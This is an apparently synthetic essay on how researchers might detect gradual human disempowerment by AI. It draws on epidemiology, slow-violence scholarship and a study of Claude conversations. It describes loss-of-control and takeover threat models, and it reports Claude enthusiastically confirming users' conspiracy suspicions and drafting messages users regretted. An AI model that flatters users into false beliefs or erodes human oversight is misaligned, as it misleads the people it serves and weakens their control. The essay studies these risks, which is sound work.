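# Detecting slow, cumulative loss of human agency to AI

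## Gradual disempowerment and the limits of incident reports

Gradual disempowerment is the possible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through the piecemeal adoption of artificial intelligence (AI), without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), released in January. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a revised version in July as *Position* (2025). Earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk mostly concerned people who misuse AI, for example to build biological weapons, and AI systems that seize power abruptly. Both involve an act that someone could detect, but a gradual loss may not, and it is not obvious how anyone could tell that it was under way.

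Public health has dealt with roughly similar harms, which build up slowly. A smoker's cancer cannot be traced to any single cigarette, so reports of individual incidents would never have revealed the danger of smoking. Epidemiologists found it by comparing groups of people over decades. Whether their methods could also detect a loss of human influence depends first on what exactly people would be losing.

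### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, governments and cultures now broadly produce what people want. They call this "alignment", a word AI researchers normally use for the match between an AI system's behaviour and its designers' intentions. Here it means that there is some connection between what people prefer and what they get, though nothing guarantees that connection. It does not imply that existing institutions are just.

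People keep their influence over institutions through two kinds of control. Explicit control is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit control exists because institutions cannot run without people. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, which they then spend on things they want. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, consumer spending made up about 70 percent of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP had stayed near 60 percent for over a century. A government needs its citizens' taxes and service, so it has reason to educate them and keep them willing to contribute. It also acts through officials who can bend a rule and soldiers who can refuse an order. Culture is constrained in a similar way, since an ideology that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear along with them.

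On this account, implicit control may matter more than voting, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. The nearest thing to a test is the rentier state, a country whose government is funded by oil or similar revenue rather than taxes. People who pay no tax participate less in politics, and rulers can use the revenue to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because oil states still need people to run nearly everything else.

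The rest of the argument applies only if AI can do most of the work and most of the thinking. Institutions would then need people less, and both kinds of control would weaken together. A strike has little force against an employer who can replace the strikers with software. A government that gets its revenue from AI profits loses little by ignoring voters. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could compete for that work as well.

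Gradual disempowerment can happen without any AI system seeking power or any person wanting the result, mostly because each handover to AI benefits whoever makes it. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a state that relies on people for its defence and administration fears falling behind a rival. Even before AI can do a job, students and employers stop investing in the skills they expect it to have soon, which leaves fewer people able to do the job and makes the handover more likely.

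The argument has two further premises, both of which would make the drift worse. The first is that institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive media, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. The second is that weakness in one system can spread to others, as when companies use their economic power to lobby governments. The conclusion is that humanity could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", perhaps irreversibly, and in the extreme case unable to keep itself alive.

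### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous or even grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs.

Relative disempowerment could look like success. GDP grows quickly and people live on dividends or a basic income, while AI systems make a rising share of the decisions about what to produce. Crime falls, public services improve and elections go ahead, but politicians ask AI systems what to legislate and even what the existing law is. For culture, the paper draws a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and intertribal ties are in some ways livelier than ever, but who remain at the margins of modern states. Absolute disempowerment would be grimmer, with AI businesses outbidding people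 for land and energy, necessities becoming unaffordable in a nominally rich economy, and citizens living under rules they cannot understand without help from AI.

The distinction between absolute and relative disempowerment matters for detection because many of the statistics governments watch, such as income, crime and life expectancy, measure welfare. Absolute disempowerment would show up in these statistics, though probably too late, while relative disempowerment might improve them.

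*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, counts disempowerment as permanent only if surviving humans lose the practical ability to challenge decisions or revise the arrangements that govern AI, and have no realistic means of getting it back. This could be true even if the survivors were numerous and well off. Handing AI a task that people used to do does not meet this definition by itself.

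### A forecast, and a disputed one

The full scenario is a forecast. Nobody has measured a society losing control of its institutions to AI, and Kulveit and colleagues do not claim to have done so. Some of their premises are also better supported than others. The premise that economies and states have depended on human work is an observation. The premise that AI will replace most of this work is a prediction, and the premise that institutions will then stop serving people is an inference from partial precedents such as the rentier states. There is little data even on the smaller question of how AI affects individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed real conversations with AI assistants, found little earlier empirical work to build on.

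*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, disputes the paper's economic argument. Human wages may vanish, but if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and if AI systems do earn wages, people can tax them. The likely result is then an extreme concentration of power among a few humans. For *everyone* to lose out, the AI systems would probably have to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what people want from them. According to the notes, all humans could lose power without misalignment, but this is, at a guess, ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

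This objection matters for measuring the loss, even to people who reject it. The human share of income could stay at 100 percent while nearly every human lost influence, so researchers have to specify whose influence they are measuring.

The same notes point out that delegation can be good. A person who hands a decision to a competent and loyal assistant may get more of what they want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. If that is right, we can't measure lost influence by counting delegated tasks.

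A different criticism comes from sociology. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that a smooth slide is less likely than gradual scenarios suggest, because real societies quarrel, mobilise and reverse course, sometimes in anticipation of a change, whereas the feedback loops in these scenarios only ever make matters worse. This seems fair about the forecast, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and norms that favour human agency. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more benefit a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. In a later essay, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit adds that people tend to expect rescue from whichever system they are not discussing at the moment. They say that the state will regulate the economy, or that culture will restrain the state.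 Each answer is reasonable alone, but the falling need for people weakens all of these systems at once.

People usually have to notice a problem before they resist it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that most of the work can wait because a gradual problem gives society time to understand it and respond with better tools than exist today. This argument relies heavily on people noticing the problem, but gradual changes are not easy to see.

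### An office where nothing goes wrong

Imagine a benefits office that decides who receives disability payments. In the first year, an AI system drafts its letters, and in the second, it sorts claims by urgency. Then it recommends a decision on each claim, which an officer reads and signs. A year later, it settles the simple claims alone, and officers see only the claims it flags. Managers approve each step after a trial, claimants wait less, and errors fall. When officers retire, the office does not replace them.

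Suppose that each year officers give up a tenth of the decisions they still make themselves. After ten years they make about 35 percent of the decisions they once made. The biggest drop, from 100 to 90 percent, came in the first year, and every annual review since then has shown a smaller drop than the one before.

An incident report needs a date, a fault or misuse, and usually someone who was harmed. A wrongly refused payment would qualify. But no officer in this office any longer has both the authority and the knowledge to tell a claimant that the rule does not fit the case, and a minister who wanted to change how the office weighs medical evidence would have to ask the software supplier. These losses did not happen on a particular day, so a database of AI incidents could be complete by its own standard and hold no entry for this office. A reader might then wrongly conclude that nothing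 was amiss there.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, faces the same difficulty in risk analysis. Chin breaks each of six AI risks into a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event (a change in circumstances) and a consequence. For biological weapons, the event is the release of the agent, which is easy to identify. For gradual loss of control, the event is AI displacing human labour, a trend over years that no one could log as a single occurrence. Chin therefore describes the risk as having no single responsible actor or defining event.

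Chin's historical parallel is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share indices plunged and rebounded in under half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. Automated trading had been spreading through the market for years. That buildup ended in an event, as it does in the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's related account, in which small AI harms weaken society until a trigger causes collapse. But a record that begins with the crash omits the years that made it possible, and the changes at the benefits office may never lead to a comparable event.

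*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same worry about armed forces, where people might cede authority before anyone detects their small losses of control. It calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and suggests that longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects over time, might then detect it before the worst effects occur.

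### Some terms from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have long done such studies. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), they examine whether a population's exposure to a substance is associated with a change in how often a disease occurs. Smoking can illustrate the basic vocabulary.

Exposure is contact with a possible cause of harm, such as tobacco smoke. The outcome is the change that the exposure may cause, such as lung cancer or death. A cohort is a group of people whom researchers follow over time. At the start, nobody in the cohort has the outcome, and the researchers record who is exposed. *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) reports on a cohort of 34,439 male British doctors who described their smoking habits in November 1951. The researchers updated that information periodically and tracked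 cancer deaths until November 2001.

Relative risk is the risk of the outcome among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. Ricchetti-Masterson, Lopes and Yeatts (2013), in *Summary of Epidemiologic Measures of Association*, prefer the name "risk ratio", which they consider more precise. *Tobacco smoking and all-cause mortality in a large Australian cohort study* estimates that 44.6 percent of male smokers alive at 45 would die by 75, against 18.9 percent of male non-smokers, a relative risk of about 2.4.

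Confounding occurs when another factor is associated with the exposure and also affects the outcome, which creates or distorts the difference between the groups. Smokers might also drink more or earn less, so the Australian researchers adjusted their figures for alcohol intake, socioeconomic status and other factors. Dose-response is a pattern in which more exposure goes with more of the outcome. In the same study, compared with people who had never smoked, those who smoked around ten cigarettes a day died at roughly twice the rate, and those who smoked 25 or more died at four to five times the rate. This pattern makes a causal explanation more believable, although a confounder that rises with the exposure can also produce it.

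In the benefits office, the exposure would be handing decisions to AI, and the outcome would be a loss of influence among officers or claimants. This is an adaptation, not an established method, and its weakness is that nobody records a loss of influence the way doctors certify deaths. The share of automated decisions, which the office already has, can't measure that loss because it measures the exposure. A study that used it for both would find that delegation disempowers people whatever the facts were.

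### Three separate questions

Suppose officers overturned 12 percent of the AI system's recommendations in its first year and 1 percent in its sixth (these figures are also invented). The natural conclusion, that AI had taken over the office for good, combines three claims that each need their own evidence.

If officers overturn fewer of the AI's recommendations, they may have stopped checking them, or the recommendations may have improved so much that few need changing. The overturn rate alone cannot establish whether the officers' influence has fallen. One test would be to insert some plainly wrong recommendations and count how many the officers catch.

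AI may not have caused the fall. Budget cuts may have doubled each officer's caseload over the same years, in which case officers might have approved a human colleague's recommendations with as little scrutiny. To address this confounding, a researcher would again need a comparison, here with offices that had the cuts but not the software. The problem is at least as serious for whole economies. A drop in labour's share of GDP, one of the indicators Kulveit and colleagues propose, would suggest that workers had lost economic influence but would not show that AI was responsible.

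The office could switch the system off tomorrow, but whether people could take over the work again depends on whether someone there still knows how to assess a claim, the law still lets officers decide, and there is money to hire more of them. An office that has delegated nearly everything but kept its trained staff might recover within weeks, while one that has delegated much less might struggle to because it has already lost the last person who could do the work.

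## Slow violence and harm that never becomes an event

Epidemiologists can measure a gradual harm once somebody has decided to count it. Nobody at the benefits office had decided to, because nothing seemed to be going wrong from the inside. Environmental scholars have studied this kind of omission for longer than AI researchers have, and their best-known name for the uncounted harm is "slow violence."

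The literary scholar Rob Nixon, in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), uses "slow violence" to mean harm that happens gradually and out of sight. The destruction is delayed and spreads across time and space. People typically do not regard it as violence because they tend to picture violence as an event, such as an explosion, that makes the news the same day. Poison that builds up in a river for thirty years does not make the news, and by the time people fall ill, the cause is hard to trace. Politicians have little reason to prevent the harm, since the benefit would come long after the next election.

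*Environmental Slow AI* (2026), which applies the term "slow violence" to the environmental costs of generative AI, reads Nixon as making an argument about perception rather than speed. On that reading, slowness alone does not make a harm slow violence. Lung cancer from smoking develops slowly, but governments now count the deaths and require warnings on cigarette packets, so it fits the term less well than it would have in 1940.

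### Agent Orange

One of Nixon's cases is the death toll of the Vietnam War. In 2003 the *New York Times* wrote in an editorial that the United States had killed or helped kill at least 1.5 million people "during our dozen years there". US forces had also sprayed Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with dioxin, which persists long after a war ends. Dioxin builds up in the fatty tissue of fish and ducks, which people eat. In 2002 the environmental scientist Arnold Schecter reported that people in Bien Hoa had blood dioxin levels 135 times those of people in Hanoi, far north of the spraying. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine linked seventeen medical conditions to Agent Orange, and as late as 2009 it found new evidence on Parkinson's disease and ischaemic heart disease.

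Nixon concludes that hundreds of thousands of people survived the war and later died from the herbicide, and that the editorial's phrase leaves them out. The blood measurements are good evidence of exposure because they include a comparison city. The number of deaths is much less certain, because heart disease has many causes and no doctor could tell which patients would have stayed healthy without the spraying. But the herbicide almost certainly killed some people after the war, and a count that ends with the war omits all of them.

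Any tally needs a start date and an end date, and whoever picks them partly determines the result. If each trial at the benefits office lasted six months, it could count wrongly refused claims but not the skills that officers lost over the next five years.

### Structural violence and creeping normality

Nixon was building on the idea of structural violence, which the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung introduced in 1969 to mean harm that social arrangements do to people without anyone in particular attacking them. *Slow violence and toxic geographies* (Davies, 2019) quotes Galtung's test, which is whether people's "actual somatic and mental realizations are below their potential", or roughly, whether they are less healthy or less capable than they could have been. The shortfall also has to be avoidable. For example, a death from a treatable disease is violence in this sense if the patient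 could not afford the treatment.

Nixon finds this picture too static and wants a term for harm that changes over time and becomes separated from its original cause. Yetiş and Bakırlıoğlu (2023), in *Fatalistic normalisation, daunted managerialism and afflictive condemnation as forms of slow violence*, make a similar distinction. Davies sees the two kinds of harm as connected. In the mid-twentieth century, petrochemical companies bought many former slave plantations along the Mississippi in Louisiana and built plants there. Descendants of the enslaved workers still lived next door, so an old inequality turned into a new and slower injury.

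A single survey can reveal a gap between rich and poor patients, but not a gradual change. If a survey found that disability claimants had almost no say in how the office judged them, researchers still wouldn't know whether AI had reduced their influence or they had never had any.

Creeping normality is the process by which people accept a large change because it comes in steps too small to object to. Jared Diamond used it to explain how Easter Islanders could have cut down their last trees, although other researchers dispute that history. The people living through creeping normality fail to notice the change, whereas victims of slow violence may notice the harm while everyone else ignores them. It is not clear which of these the loss of agency to AI will resemble more. The difference matters for detection, because interviews will turn up very little if people adjust to every step.

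### Out of sight to whom?

Fieldwork in Louisiana suggests that people can notice a good deal of slow harm. Davies (2018), in *Toxic Space and Time*, reports on research between 2015 and 2018 in and around St. James, a town of 877 people, about 93 percent of them African American. The town lies between Baton Rouge and New Orleans, on an 85-mile stretch of river with 136 petrochemical plants and seven oil refineries. Residents and activists call the area Cancer Alley. Davies interviewed 25 people, including residents and environmental activists, and attended church and community meetings.

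Residents described fruit trees that bore less and less and then died, leaves that had lost their green, and bullfrogs they had not seen for years. They pointed out cracks that had slowly opened around their doors. Davies calls this "slow observation". People who stay in one place for decades can see gradual changes that visitors miss, and Davies admits missing many of them at first. A woman in her early sixties had noticed every step by which a chemical plant arrives, though no single step looks like the arrival of a plant. She described the sequence: a truck goes back and forth, later there is a light post, then a storage tank, then a fence, then a "No Trespassing" sign, and "after a while you've got a full blown plant".

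Davies uses this evidence against Nixon's definition. Nixon describes slow violence as out of sight, and Davies asks, "out of sight to whom?" The residents see and smell it, and many believe it has made them ill. Nixon asked how writers could find stories arresting enough to make people care about slow harm. Davies answers that affected communities already have plenty of these stories, but that they do not count. Residents said that regulators frequently ignored their complaints, and courts and agencies often won't consider a claim of harm until an expert has translated it.

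Davies calls this dismissal epistemic violence, a term borrowed from the theorist Gayatri Spivak, and describes a cycle. Companies put plants near people with little political power, the pollution slowly harms those people, and officials discount their reports, so the plants stay and more arrive. Calling the harm invisible makes things worse, because it suggests that nobody has complained.

This is a little unfair to Nixon, who also writes that fights over what counts as violence are tied to fights over who counts as a witness. Still, the objection changes what a monitoring system would have to do. Researchers need better instruments to detect a harm that nobody can see, but if people have already seen and reported it, the first job is to find out what happened to their reports.

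The residents' evidence is stronger for some claims than for others. Many of them avoided tap water because they thought it was contaminated. They had reason to worry, since Davies notes that the town's supply was over the legal limit for trihalomethanes at the time. But trihalomethanes also form when waterworks add chlorine, so the violation does not show that the plants were responsible. One resident's remark that everyone there knows someone with cancer is weaker evidence, since people in most towns could say the same. Davies also found some interviewees through environmental campaigners, who probably know more worried people than average. The official figures have limits too, because the US inventory of toxic releases relies on companies' own reports.

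### Woburn

Residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, managed to get their suspicion tested. The sociologist Phil Brown studied what they did and called it popular epidemiology, in which laypeople gather evidence about illness and bring in experts to help interpret it.

In 1972 doctors diagnosed leukaemia in Anne Anderson's young son. Anderson kept meeting other local families with the same diagnosis and began to suspect the tap water, which smelled and tasted bad. Officials were not persuaded. In 1979 tests found trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, in two of the town's wells, and the state closed them. Anderson and a local minister, Bruce Young, collected reports of cases and mapped them. Several cases were close together in the part of town those wells had supplied.

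State health officials investigated and confirmed an excess, but could not explain it. Twelve Woburn children had developed leukaemia between 1969 and 1979, when about five cases would have been expected. Residents then worked with biostatisticians at Harvard, and volunteers telephoned thousands of households to ask about illnesses and pregnancies. The resulting study, published in 1986, linked water from the two wells to childhood leukaemia and some problems around birth. Critics objected that the volunteers and families knew the study's purpose, which could have affected the answers.

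A later state study, published in 2002, compared 19 children with leukaemia to children without it. The odds of leukaemia were about eight times as high if the mother had drunk water from the wells during pregnancy. But with so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio ran from 0.7 to about 95, so the data were also compatible with no effect. The study found no clear link between leukaemia and the water the children drank themselves.

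The residents were therefore right that there was an excess of cases and that the water was contaminated. It is plausible that the water caused the leukaemia, but decades of work have not settled whether it did. A doctor had already diagnosed each case, so Anderson could count sick children without first having to define leukaemia. People worried about AI do not have this advantage, because anyone who tried to map lost influence would first have to decide what counts as a case.

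### Teo's three levels

In *Artificial intelligence and its ‘slow violence’ to human rights* (2025), the human rights scholar Sue Anne Teo applies Nixon's term to AI. Lawyers usually ask whether an AI system breaches a particular right, such as privacy. Teo argues that AI also wears away the assumptions that human rights depend on, and does so at three levels.

Human rights are supposed to help individuals hold much more powerful bodies to account, but people are increasingly unable to understand how an AI system has harmed them or to make anyone answer for it. *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Challenge the Conceptual Foundations* (Teo, 2022) identifies mismatches between human rights law and AI in how noticeable the harms are, when they occur and what causes them. For example, a claimant may not realise that software keeps placing them at the bottom of a queue, whereas they would know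 if an officer turned them away.

At the second level, AI undermines the reasons behind specific rights, including privacy, freedom of expression and freedom of thought. For example, a right to free thought needs little enforcement while nobody can access other people's thoughts. It may need much more once companies can infer people's opinions from their behaviour and adjust what they read. The third level is human dignity, the idea on which these rights rest. Teo argues that even broad interpretations of dignity cannot deal with some of the new problems. A related article, *The Unbearable Likeness of Being* (2025), suggests that one such problem is how AI systems group people by their likeness to others and treat them accordingly, while giving them little say in it.

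Only the first level is suited to measurement. Researchers could ask people each year whether they knew that AI had played a part in a decision about them, whether anyone could explain it, and whether a complaint had ever changed the outcome. No survey could establish that the justification for privacy had unravelled, because that is a philosophical claim. Unlike dioxin, which injures people, the slow violence Teo describes damages a framework of law and ideas, so a further argument is needed to show who is worse off as a result. Teo gives a reasonable account of how rights could weaken without a violation that a court could rule on, but it doesn't establish whether they have weakened or by how much.

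Davies's question about who sees the harm also applies to AI research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers and found that none named Black communities. Other researchers had documented cumulative harms to Black people in health care, hiring and speech recognition, but they mostly called these harms bias and published the work as ethics. Someone who searched only the safety literature for gradual harm could conclude that nobody had found any.

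### If people chose it and liked it

Most people who use AI choose to, whereas nobody in St. James chose to live beside a tank farm. A man might let an assistant plan his work, write his messages and advise him about his friends for five years. He might agree to every step, like the result and be willing to do it again, but now struggle to write a difficult letter by himself. It is unclear whether anyone would have done violence to him.

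Galtung's definition might still count the man's case as violence, because it requires no attacker or unhappy victim, only an avoidable gap between what he can do and what he could have done. Yetiş and Bakırlıoğlu go further and argue that slow violence often works through people's own participation, as they absorb the power relations around them and experience this as autonomy. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* raises a similar concern that AI may change who people are as autonomous beings, as well as how they behave. If so, the man's approval is weak evidence that he is fine, because the assistant may have helped to produce it.

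There are still good reasons to resist the word "violence". Davies, who defends the term "slow violence", concedes that calling something violent normally implies brutality and intent, and that the word will no longer distinguish anything if people stretch it to cover everything. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) reports a similar objection from critics of the phrase "AI colonialism", who argue that historical colonialism involved brutal physical violence and its supposed digital successor does not.

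Davies's own argument raises a further difficulty, because it depends on believing what people say about their lives. It would be strange to believe the residents of St. James when they complain but overrule this man when he says he is happy. And if his contentment counts as a symptom of harm, it is hard to see what could count as evidence that he was unharmed.

On balance, "violence" seems the wrong word for his case, at least if he understood what he was giving up and could relearn it. It is more defensible when the loss falls on people who had no choice, such as the claimants at the benefits office, who never picked the software its officers enjoy using. Even then, "harm" or "loss" is usually enough. Nixon wanted a term that would rouse the public, but measurement requires terms that people with different politics can apply to the same case and get the same answer.

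### Testimony as evidence

A monitor at the benefits office would first have to decide whom to ask. Managers would probably report shorter queues, and officers might report less drudgery. Refused claimants would report other things, and so would people who gave up halfway through the application, whom a customer survey would never reach. If the monitor asked only managers and officers, the results could be accurate and still miss most of the loss.

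Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, suggest that repeated reassurance from a chatbot might gradually weaken someone's independent judgment without any one conversation being clearly harmful. They offer this as a mechanism to investigate, without assuming that repeated use is harmful. To investigate it, the monitor would also have to question the same people repeatedly over time.

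Diaries are useful for this because slow observation relies on memory, and people sometimes remember the past as better than it was. Each month, for example, every officer could write down one claim they would have decided differently from the AI, and what happened when they tried to do so. A researcher could then compare entries from the fifth year with those from the first, and interview officers about why the entries had changed.

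Affected groups can keep records too. A claimants' association could log every decision its members receive, whether it came with a reason they could understand, and how long it took them to reach someone with the power to change it. It would need to log good experiences as well, or the record could only show decline. Woburn is a fair model for the next step. The residents' map gave researchers a specific suspicion, which they could check against separate information about which homes had received water from which wells.

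*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that sorts large numbers of public social media posts in which people report harm from AI. This method can pick up a complaint as soon as someone posts it, while incident databases depend on press coverage or formal documents. The paper presents it as an initial search for problems and still recommends interviews. People who post are unlikely to be typical, and the method cannot detect a harm until someone posts about it.

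Some people will never speak because they do not know that anything has happened. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), which classifies emotional harms from chatbots, points out that the timescale of a harm affects whether the person experiencing it can perceive it. The comparison with pollution is weakest here. The pollution in St. James may have killed the fruit trees, but residents could still see that the trees were dead. Heavy reliance on AI could weaken the judgment a person would need to notice the reliance. Some participants would presumably also have an assistant write their diaries.

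Testimony is better evidence of effects than of causes. A claimant can report that nobody would explain a refusal, but usually can't tell whether the software or a budget cut caused it. Silence is harder to interpret. People may be silent because they have lost nothing, or because they have stopped expecting an answer. Davies describes the second in much of Cancer Alley, where resignation is more common than organised protest. Confident reports can also be mistaken. An officer could sincerely write every month that she was in charge of her decisions, yet approve every plainly wrong recommendation that a researcher had planted in her queue.

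## Measuring the agency of individuals

People can be mistaken about their own agency, so researchers need evidence that does not depend on self-reports. They can study what people ask AI systems to do, or test what people can do without AI. Either way, they need a definition of what a person could lose. *Who's in Charge?* gives the most developed one. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, wrote the paper with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

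### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call people situationally disempowered to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not authentically theirs, or act in ways that do not fit their values. "Values" here means the principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences. "Situational" means that the standard applies within a person's circumstances, whatever they are. A prisoner, for example, has few options but can still understand them and choose according to their values.

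Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might instead pressure them into ranking economic needs above conservation, even though that isn't really their view. Or they might see the forest accurately and care about it, but run short of time and submit an AI-written comment that argues for a position they don't hold.

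Many changes that people blame on AI fall outside this definition. Deference is not disempowering in itself, since children rightly defer to their parents and most patients to their doctors. A change in behaviour is not disempowering in itself either, because nearly all technology changes behaviour. Losing a skill counts as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the situation accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on those values.

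In another respect, the definition is very broad, because everyone has some false beliefs and so counts as disempowered to some extent, with or without AI. Researchers can usefully measure whether an AI system leaves a person further from the truth, or from their own values, than they would otherwise have been.

### GPS and the public comment

A sailor who uses GPS may forget how to navigate by the stars. Sharma and colleagues do not count this as disempowerment, which seems right while GPS works, because the sailor knows where the ship is and can take it where they want to go. But if the satellite signal fails, the sailor is lost and becomes disempowered under the definition, although the sailor's abilities have not changed.

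This happens because the definition covers outcomes but not capacities, so it doesn't capture growing dependence on something a supplier might withdraw, change or make unaffordable. That is a serious omission for gradual disempowerment, since people who can't manage without a system have little leverage over whoever runs it.

The public comment is a harder case. Suppose a resident gladly lets an AI system write the comment, skims it and sends it. If the comment matches what the resident believes, they have lost no agency under the definition, even if they made little effort. But if it supports a different position, they have acted against their own values. The resident could be satisfied in both cases, so a researcher would have to find out what they believed beforehand, for instance by asking them to state their position in one sentence before they open the assistant.

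Even that would not settle every case, because the resident might read the draft, find its argument for the development convincing and change their mind. This could be ordinary persuasion, or it could be the inauthentic value judgment that the definition describes. Asking the resident again a month later, after they had heard the other side, would help a little. But people can hold a view for years without examining it, and it is not obvious when such a view becomes their own.

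### A week of conversations

Chat transcripts rarely reveal what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential. This means features of a conversation that could lead to situational disempowerment, whether or not they do. Doctors have this potential with every patient because they control prescriptions and explain the illness, but whether it does harm depends on how the doctor behaves.

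The researchers started with 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model first screened out conversations that had little bearing on the question, such as purely technical requests, or in which the user had malicious aims. A larger Claude model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales, one for each part of the definition. On the scale for actions, a conversation would be rated mild if the user keeps authority over their decisions but asks "should I send this now?", and severe if the user hands over many decisions in several areas of life.

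Severe ratings were rare. The most common kind concerned beliefs. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. In these conversations, Claude often agreed enthusiastically with something the user already suspected, for example that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. It seldom invented falsehoods. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was less common, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. At the 0.076 percent rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day in the severe category for beliefs.

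The rates varied by topic. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5 percent on health and fewer than 1 percent on software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use. The 8 percent figure is not directly comparable with the 0.076 percent, which excludes moderate ratings. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages to send word for word, and Claude supplied them, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying.

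Signs of actual harm were much rarer than moderate or severe potential for harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or lost money because of it. In 0.018 percent, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, and made remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actual case of a distorted value judgment. These figures are probably too low, because people seldom return to a chat to report a regret, and most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it.

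The ratings are rough. The larger model's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 percent of the time, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The model could rate a conversation moderate when a person rated it mild and still count as agreeing, and the 8 percent figure depends on the line between mild and moderate. The screening step also dropped a little over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Because Claude models rated conversations with Claude, they may have missed some of the flattery that Claude tends to produce.

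Sharma and colleagues also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis. About one conversation in 300 had signs of severe vulnerability. As each condition became more severe, disempowerment potential and signs of actual harm generally became more common. This resembles a dose-response pattern, but the same model rated everything from the same transcript, so an alarming tone could have raised all the ratings.

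### The rise in 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the week in December could not show a trend. To look for one, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Signs of actual harm also rose that summer, then fell towards the end of the period.

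Several things other than a loss of agency among Claude's users could have produced the rise in 2025. People brought more personal topics to Claude, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. They may have become more willing to disclose their troubles. The mix of people who rate conversations may also have changed. If Claude made fewer coding mistakes, for example, fewer annoyed programmers would have clicked thumbs down, and personal conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated. Anthropic also released new models shortly before the sharpest increase, but the rise took several months, and an effect of the models alone should have appeared more abruptly.

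Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, and the same was true for value judgments and actions. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs that a user's value judgments or actions had actually been distorted, probably because those signs often included regret.

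A company that watched only its satisfaction scores would therefore miss most of the problem, and training its models to raise those scores might make it worse. But the evidence on training is less worrying than the ratings suggest. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. The high ratings may also be harmless, because people sometimes want to defer and are content with the result.

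### Following people instead of conversations

The largest gap in this evidence is that the researchers analysed each conversation separately and never linked conversations from the same person. Suppose, for illustration, that ten in every thousand conversations have severe potential. They could come from ten people who had one each, or from one person who asked Claude what to do on ten consecutive nights. The rate is the same in both cases, and it would also stay the same if everyone began talking to Claude twice as often, although each person's exposure would double.

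The study therefore can't measure anyone's cumulative exposure, because that would require a record of each person's use over time, ideally across every assistant they use. It could also miss the people who delegate most. Someone who asks for help with a single text message each day might have 365 mild conversations in a year and no severe ones.

*PAUSE* (2026), which describes a tool for reflecting on one's own use of AI, summarises a four-week randomised trial with 981 participants. Those who used a chatbot more became lonelier and more emotionally dependent, and socialised less with real people. But if participants could choose how much to chat, loneliness may have caused some of the chatting.

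Subramanya and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers twice. Heavier users of generative AI reported more dependence on it, and workers who were more dependent reported a greater decline in their skills. As *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) notes, the workers reported only the decline they perceived, and nobody had tested their skills. Some may have overestimated or underestimated the decline.

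### Taking the AI away

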